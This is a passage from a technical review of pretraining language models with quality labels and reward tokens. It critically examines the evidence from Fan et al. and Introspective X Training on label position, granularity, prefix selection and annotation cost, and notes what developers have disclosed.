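In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) compared labels placed before the text with labels placed after it, using models of 1.5 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. If a document was too long for one training sequence, they repeated the label in each part so that it stayed in the model's context. They left out the label 10% of the time.

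The labels included quality scores in two forms, whole numbers from 3 to 5 and two-digit scores on a finer scale. Fan and colleagues call this a difference in granularity, but this refers to the number of levels on the scale, not the amount of text a label covers. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, on which a model without labels averaged 46.7%.

| Quality label | Before the text | After the text |
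|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers from 3 to 5 | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Two-digit score | 47.3% | 46.8% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that labels placed before the text should make fine distinctions, while quality scores placed after it work better when they are coarse. They suggest that predicting an exact score at the end takes up too much of the model's learning. In support, they found that the model trained with two-digit scores after the text represented document quality slightly better, but topics less well, than the model trained with coarse scores.

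The accuracy figures are weak evidence for these conclusions. When the scores come before the text, the entire advantage of two-digit scores comes from two of the nine tests, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. When they come after the text, coarse scores lead only because of Social IQA, on which the two-digit model scored 36.5% and every other model in the main comparison scored at least 40%. Without that test, both averages are 48.0%.

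The tests also do not measure whether a label steers the model's writing. For reward tokens, the results are mainly relevant to the choice between two bins and many. Fan and colleagues mention a closer design by Khalifa and colleagues, who placed document identifiers at the start, at the end or repeatedly within the text. Khalifa's group did this to trace a model's knowledge back to its sources.

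### Separating the unit from the method

The available evidence on units, positions and levels is of very different quality.

| Comparison | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Sentence tags and document tags | a statement by Korbak and colleagues, without figures |
| Token filtering and document filtering | controlled comparison by Rathi and Radford |
| Labels before and after the text | controlled comparison by Fan and colleagues, without a test of steering |
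| Few and many quality levels | controlled comparison by Fan and colleagues, without a test of steering |
| Regular and random placement | models from separate projects, *Beyond Safe Data* and *Safety Pretraining* |

Different studies label different units of text, from single sentences to whole documents, as in *Introspective X Training*, which uses one label per document. Comparing their scores does not show which unit works best, because the studies also differ in model size, training text and the purpose of the label.

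Settling the question would take at least five models with the same corpus, scorer and training budget:

- one with a single tag at the start of each document;
- one with the document's tag repeated before every sentence;
- one with a separate tag for each sentence;
- one without tags, trained only on the good sentences of intact documents;
- one without tags, trained only on good documents.

The thresholds should mark the same share of the text as good in every case. Comparing the first two models would then show the effect of repeating the document tag. Comparing the repeated document tag with the sentence tags would show the value of scoring each sentence separately. Comparing sentence tags with training only on good sentences would separate the effect of tagging from that of filtering when both are applied to sentences, which was not possible in the 2023 study.

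The researchers would also need to generate text in two ways, with a good token only at the start and with one before every sentence, and compare texts of equal length. They should include long texts, where a document tag has its advantage. A classifier not used for tagging should score the results. At the scale of the 2023 study, each run would take about $2.5 \cdot 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, or a few hours on one current data-centre GPU, so it would be practical to repeat every run several times.

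If repeated document tags worked as well as sentence tags, developers could score whole documents and avoid judging sentences out of context. If sentence tags worked better, but training only on good sentences worked equally well, the advantage reported in 2023 would come more from working at the sentence level than from the tags.

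## Larger models and tags for quality

The models that Korbak's team pretrained were too small to solve math problems or write much useful code. The most detailed evidence on score labels at a larger scale comes from *Introspective X Training*, in which researchers at NVIDIA and three universities trained models of 7.5 and 12 billion parameters on documents with quality labels. Ximing Lu, one of the paper's two first authors, had also led the work on Quark.

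The researchers measured the models' capabilities but did not test them for toxicity, leaks of personal data or vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Under their scoring rules, a polished, well-informed essay in favour of a massacre could get the top label. The results can show how well a label steers a large model's problem-solving, but not whether the toxicity reductions found in 2023 hold at this scale.

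### How a document gets its label

The judge is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model. It reasons about a document, then rates it from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency. It also gives an overall score from 1 to 5 and a critique of one or two sentences. No formula connects the overall score to the five ratings.

"Quality" here mostly means dense, expert writing. A geometry worksheet on the converse and contrapositive of a statement scored 3 overall. It got 5 for efficiency and 4 for educational value, but only 2 for expertise because the logic was elementary.

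The overall score becomes one of five labels in ordinary text: low, medium-low, medium, medium-high or high. One label covers the whole document, so the study does not help to decide between tagging sentences and tagging documents. For a label $\ell$ and a document $d$, the pretraining loss is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(\ell) - \log \pi_\theta(d \mid \ell)$$

The first term trains the model to predict the label. Unlike a sentence tag, the label has no text before it, so the model can learn little more from this term than how common each label is. Fan and colleagues left labels out of the loss when they placed them before the text. Neither study compares including labels in the loss with leaving them out, but the difference is probably small for a label of a few tokens.

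In fine-tuning, the label goes into the system message, the instructions at the start of a conversation. The loss excludes that message, so the model uses the label without learning to predict it.

At test time, the researchers tried putting each of the five labels in front of the questions, as well as no label, and reported the best choice. The 2023 procedure, by contrast, always used the good token.

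### Training from scratch

The researchers trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens of Dolmino, a public mixture rich in mathematics and code. They labelled only two of its sources, Crane Math and Crane Code, which supplied about 22% of the training tokens. They also trained a second model on the same mixture without labels.

| Test | Standard training | Labelled training |
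|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 58.1 | 56.1 |
| RACE (reading) | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Average | 43.1 | 48.7 |

The four mathematics and code tests account for 88% of the average gain, which is unsurprising because the labels covered only mathematics and code. The largest gain is on GSM8K, whose training questions are part of Dolmino. The paper gives no error bars for these scores.

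### Scores under each label

A second experiment gives separate scores for each label. The researchers trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 95 billion tokens without labels, then continued training it on the Dolmino mixture, again labelling only the two Crane sources.

| Prefix | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
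| low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| high | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

A model that continued training on the same text without labels also averaged 46.8. Labelled training therefore improved scores on these tests only when a label came before the question, as probability theory predicts.

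The labels affect the model's performance, most clearly on GSM8K, where accuracy rises with every step from low to high and more than doubles overall. The pattern is weaker on MATH and HumanEval, where the medium-high label does best. On MBPP, the lower labels do slightly better than the higher ones.

The researchers attribute the results on code to their scoring rules, which they wrote for explanatory text. In a separate training run on Swallow Code, a collection of programs, only about 3.5% of documents got the top score. With the high label, 11.7% of the resulting model's MBPP attempts failed because they tried to import unavailable software, compared with 4.1% with medium-low. On HumanEval, the model scored 36.0 with the high label and 44.8 with medium-low, while standard training scored 35.6. Conditioning on the best bin, as in the 2023 procedure, would have gained almost nothing over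 standard training here.

### Whether the choice of prefix inflates the scores

The researchers chose prefixes by their scores on the benchmarks themselves and mention no separate set of questions for making the choice. This favours prefixes that scored well by chance. If six equally good prefixes each had a random error of one point in their scores, the highest-scoring one would look about 1.3 points better than it was. With fifty prefixes, it would look about 2.2 points better.

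The standard model got the same search, which cancels some of this bias. The main Dolmino comparison also appears to use one label, medium-high, for all eight tests, since the published scores match those for that label. Choosing the high label in advance would have given a gain of 4.9 points instead of 6.3, so most of the improvement does not depend on the search.

The runs on a single subject allowed more choice of label. The model trained on Crane Math gained 8.2 points on GSM8K with the medium label and 10.1 points on MATH with the medium-high label. To get both gains, a user would have to know which test a question resembled. With the high label on both tests, the gains would have been 5.5 and 9.6 points.

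A more serious problem is that a good prefix also helps the standard model. When the researchers searched for one among written critiques, the standard model's Dolmino average rose from 46.8 to 49.6 and its MATH score from 39.6 to 48.7, although it had never trained on a critique. This reduces the labelled model's lead on the Dolmino average from 6.3 points to 3.5, so a better prompt can provide part of the apparent benefit of labelled training.

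### Quality and source in one label

When only part of the corpus is labelled, a label also signals that a document came from that part. In the Dolmino runs, only documents from Crane Math or Crane Code had labels. A label of any quality level before a test question may therefore prompt the model to write in the style of those sources. The MBPP scores support this, because every label, including low, raised the score by at least seven points. However, source alone cannot explain why GSM8K scores rose steadily from the low label to the high label.

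The paper does not report a model trained with the same fixed label on every Crane document, which would separate the two effects. The closest comparison is a run in which the researchers labelled all of Dolmino, so a label no longer identified a document's source. Its average was 53.2, almost the same as with selective labelling, but most of the gain over standard training came from GSM8K, where the score rose from 29.7 to 68.5. On the other seven tests, the average gain was 1.8 points, compared with 5.5 for selective labelling.

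The researchers suggest that labelling everything helps less because quality scores are noisier for web pages. They attribute the GSM8K result to that test's training questions, which were also labelled in this run. Both explanations are plausible, but the gain elsewhere may also be smaller because part of the selective labels' effect came from identifying the source.

### The change to MBPP

All the MBPP scores above come from the researchers' modified version of the test. On the original version, the Dolmino model did much worse with labels. It scored 49.6 without a prefix, 21.8 under "high" and 12.5 under "medium-high".

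MBPP describes a function and shows an example that calls it by name. Under the high label, the model chose a different name in 58.3% of its attempts, usually a longer, more descriptive one. Almost all of these attempts failed because the test program could not find the function. When the name was right, 53.9% of attempts passed, compared with 50.3% without a prefix. The researchers therefore added the function's first line to the prompt and used this version for every model.

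The change makes sense for a test of programming ability, but the researchers are too generous in calling the original failure an artefact of the evaluation. The prompt contained the required name, and a programmer who needed that name would have received code that did not work. The label made the model follow its prompt less closely, which is a drawback of steering.

### Continued training of a 12-billion-parameter model

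The researchers also added labels late, to a 12-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 12 or 18 trillion tokens. The model combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text. The labelled phase lasted at most 34 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of 18 trillion. Separate runs used Crane Math for the mathematics tests and Swallow Code for the code tests.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
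|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 trillion tokens, before further training | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| plus standard training | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| plus labelled training | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| 18 trillion tokens, before further training | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| plus standard training | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| plus labelled training | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

Labelled training did better than standard training in seven of the eight comparisons. At 12 trillion tokens, it also improved on the starting model in every test.

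At 18 trillion tokens, however, further training on Crane Math made the model worse at mathematics, though less so with labels. Its MATH score fell from 77.6 to 69.6 with labels and to 66.1 without them. Labelled training at this stage had a clear benefit only on HumanEval.

### Smaller gains in fine-tuning

The researchers fine-tuned the 7.5-billion-parameter Dolmino models on three collections of conversations. Labels raised the average over twelve tests from 36.5 to 37.7 after fine-tuning on a general collection, from 49.2 to 50.0 on OpenThinker (a set of reasoning examples), and from 43.7 to 45.4 on a collection of long examples. On OpenThinker, the coding average fell by 0.9 points.

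The labelled models had also used labels during the Dolmino stage, so these gains combine the effects of both stages. The researchers suggest that the gains are small because developers have already selected fine-tuning data carefully, so there is little variation in quality for labels to indicate.

The researchers tried to recover finer differences by having the judge compare examples in pairs. Each example appeared in seven comparisons, and they used a statistical model to turn the results into a ranking, which they split into five groups. This raised the average on the long examples from 45.4 to 46.1. In these comparisons they also told the judge to verify answers and favour harder problems, so the improvement may come from better criteria as well as from ranking.

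### Critiques compared with labels

The researchers also trained models with the judge's critiques instead of the labels. To use critiques at test time, they had Anthropic's language model Claude search the training annotations and write typical critiques for each score. They added short phrases such as "High quality content." and tried up to fifty candidates on each model.

In the Dolmino experiment, the critique model averaged 55.7 and the label model 53.1. Nearly all of this lead comes from GSM8K, where the critique model scored 59.5 and the label model 41.2. On the other seven tests, the critique model's lead averaged only 0.4 points, and it did 5.1 points worse on MATH. The search also covered many more critiques than labels, so the critique model had more chances to score well by luck.

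In the single-subject runs, the best label beat the best critique on GSM8K (52.1 against 46.8), MATH (49.0 against 46.1) and MBPP (60.6 against 47.5), while critiques led slightly on HumanEval. The experiments support the claim that critiques can work as tags in large models, but not that they generally work better than labels. The main practical advantage of critiques is that a user can describe the desired text in more detail.

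### Keeping lower-quality documents

The researchers also tested how much low-quality text to keep. They trained models on the top one, two or three quality levels of Crane Math, with labels on every document, for up to eight passes. Including more levels gave better results on GSM8K and MATH for the same compute. The model trained on only the top level started getting worse after about $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, probably because too little text was repeated too often.

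This result supports keeping imperfect documents when high-quality text is limited. It does not compare tagging with ordinary filtering, because the filtered models also trained with labels. The comparison covers only the top three levels, so it does not show whether the two lowest are worth keeping. Even if a model benefits from mediocre mathematics, it may not benefit from abusive text.

### What annotation costs

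Training a model takes about $6N$ arithmetic operations per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters, and scoring text takes about $2N$. If a scorer with $N_s$ parameters processes $T_s$ tokens, and a model with $N_m$ parameters trains on $T_m$ tokens, the cost of scoring relative to training is

$$\frac{2N_sT_s}{6N_mT_m} = \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{N_s}{N_m}\cdot\frac{T_s}{T_m}$$

Scoring added about a third to the training compute of the 2023 toxicity run, where the scorer and the model were the same size. The same scorer would add about 0.6% to the compute for a single pass of training a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers could reduce this further by distilling the scorer into a smaller network or storing its parameters at lower precision.

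The estimated compute for the Qwen judge depends on how one counts its parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters for any one token. The table shows the compute for annotation as a share of one pass of training for the 7.5-billion-parameter model.

| Text that the judge processes | Counting 30 billion | Counting 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
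| All training documents | 133% | 13% |
| The two Crane sources in Dolmino | 21% | 2% |
| The same sources, plus an equal amount of generated text | 41% | 4% |

The paper uses this formula to compare efficiency but does not specify whether the judge counts as 30 or 3 billion parameters. It describes the judge's compute for the Dolmino run as a small fraction of training compute, which fits 3 billion better but does not rule out 30 billion.

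The active parameter count is the right one for estimating arithmetic operations. If the researchers used it, their estimate that labelled training needs up to 2.8 times less compute for the same performance is correct on this point. If they used the total, the estimate understates the saving. The amount of text the judge writes is a larger uncertainty. The paper counts the generated critiques and scores but doesn't mention the reasoning that comes before them, which could be longer than a short document.

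The researchers trained on Crane Math for up to sixteen passes, reusing the same annotations each time. Over sixteen passes, an annotation overhead of 13% of one pass is less than 1% of the total.

### Use by developers

PaLM 2, which Google introduced in 2023, is the clearest case of a large released model that used toxicity tags. Korbak and colleagues describe it as follow-up work and report that Google got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. If so, a developer may not need to score the whole corpus.

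*Dolma* (2024), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI about an open training corpus, reviews what developers had disclosed about their data. According to the review, Google used Perspective API to identify toxic text for PaLM 2 but did not specify the threshold or whether it scored sentences or documents. Google also described the control tokens in too little detail for anyone to reproduce the method. PaLM 2 therefore shows that a major developer used the idea, but provides little evidence of how well it works.

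*Dolma* describes different approaches at other companies. OpenAI removed erotic content and other documents that violated its usage policies from GPT-4's pretraining data. Meta apparently did not filter Llama 2's data for toxicity and dealt with toxic output in a later stage of training. Almost nothing was public about the data for Anthropic's Claude.

No model report from 2025 or 2026 appears to disclose using reward tokens to pretrain a released model, although such details can be easy to miss in an appendix. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model with 196 billion parameters (11 billion active), describes using reward models to score the model's answers during reinforcement learning. Companies publish so little about their training data that some may use reward tokens in pretraining without saying so.
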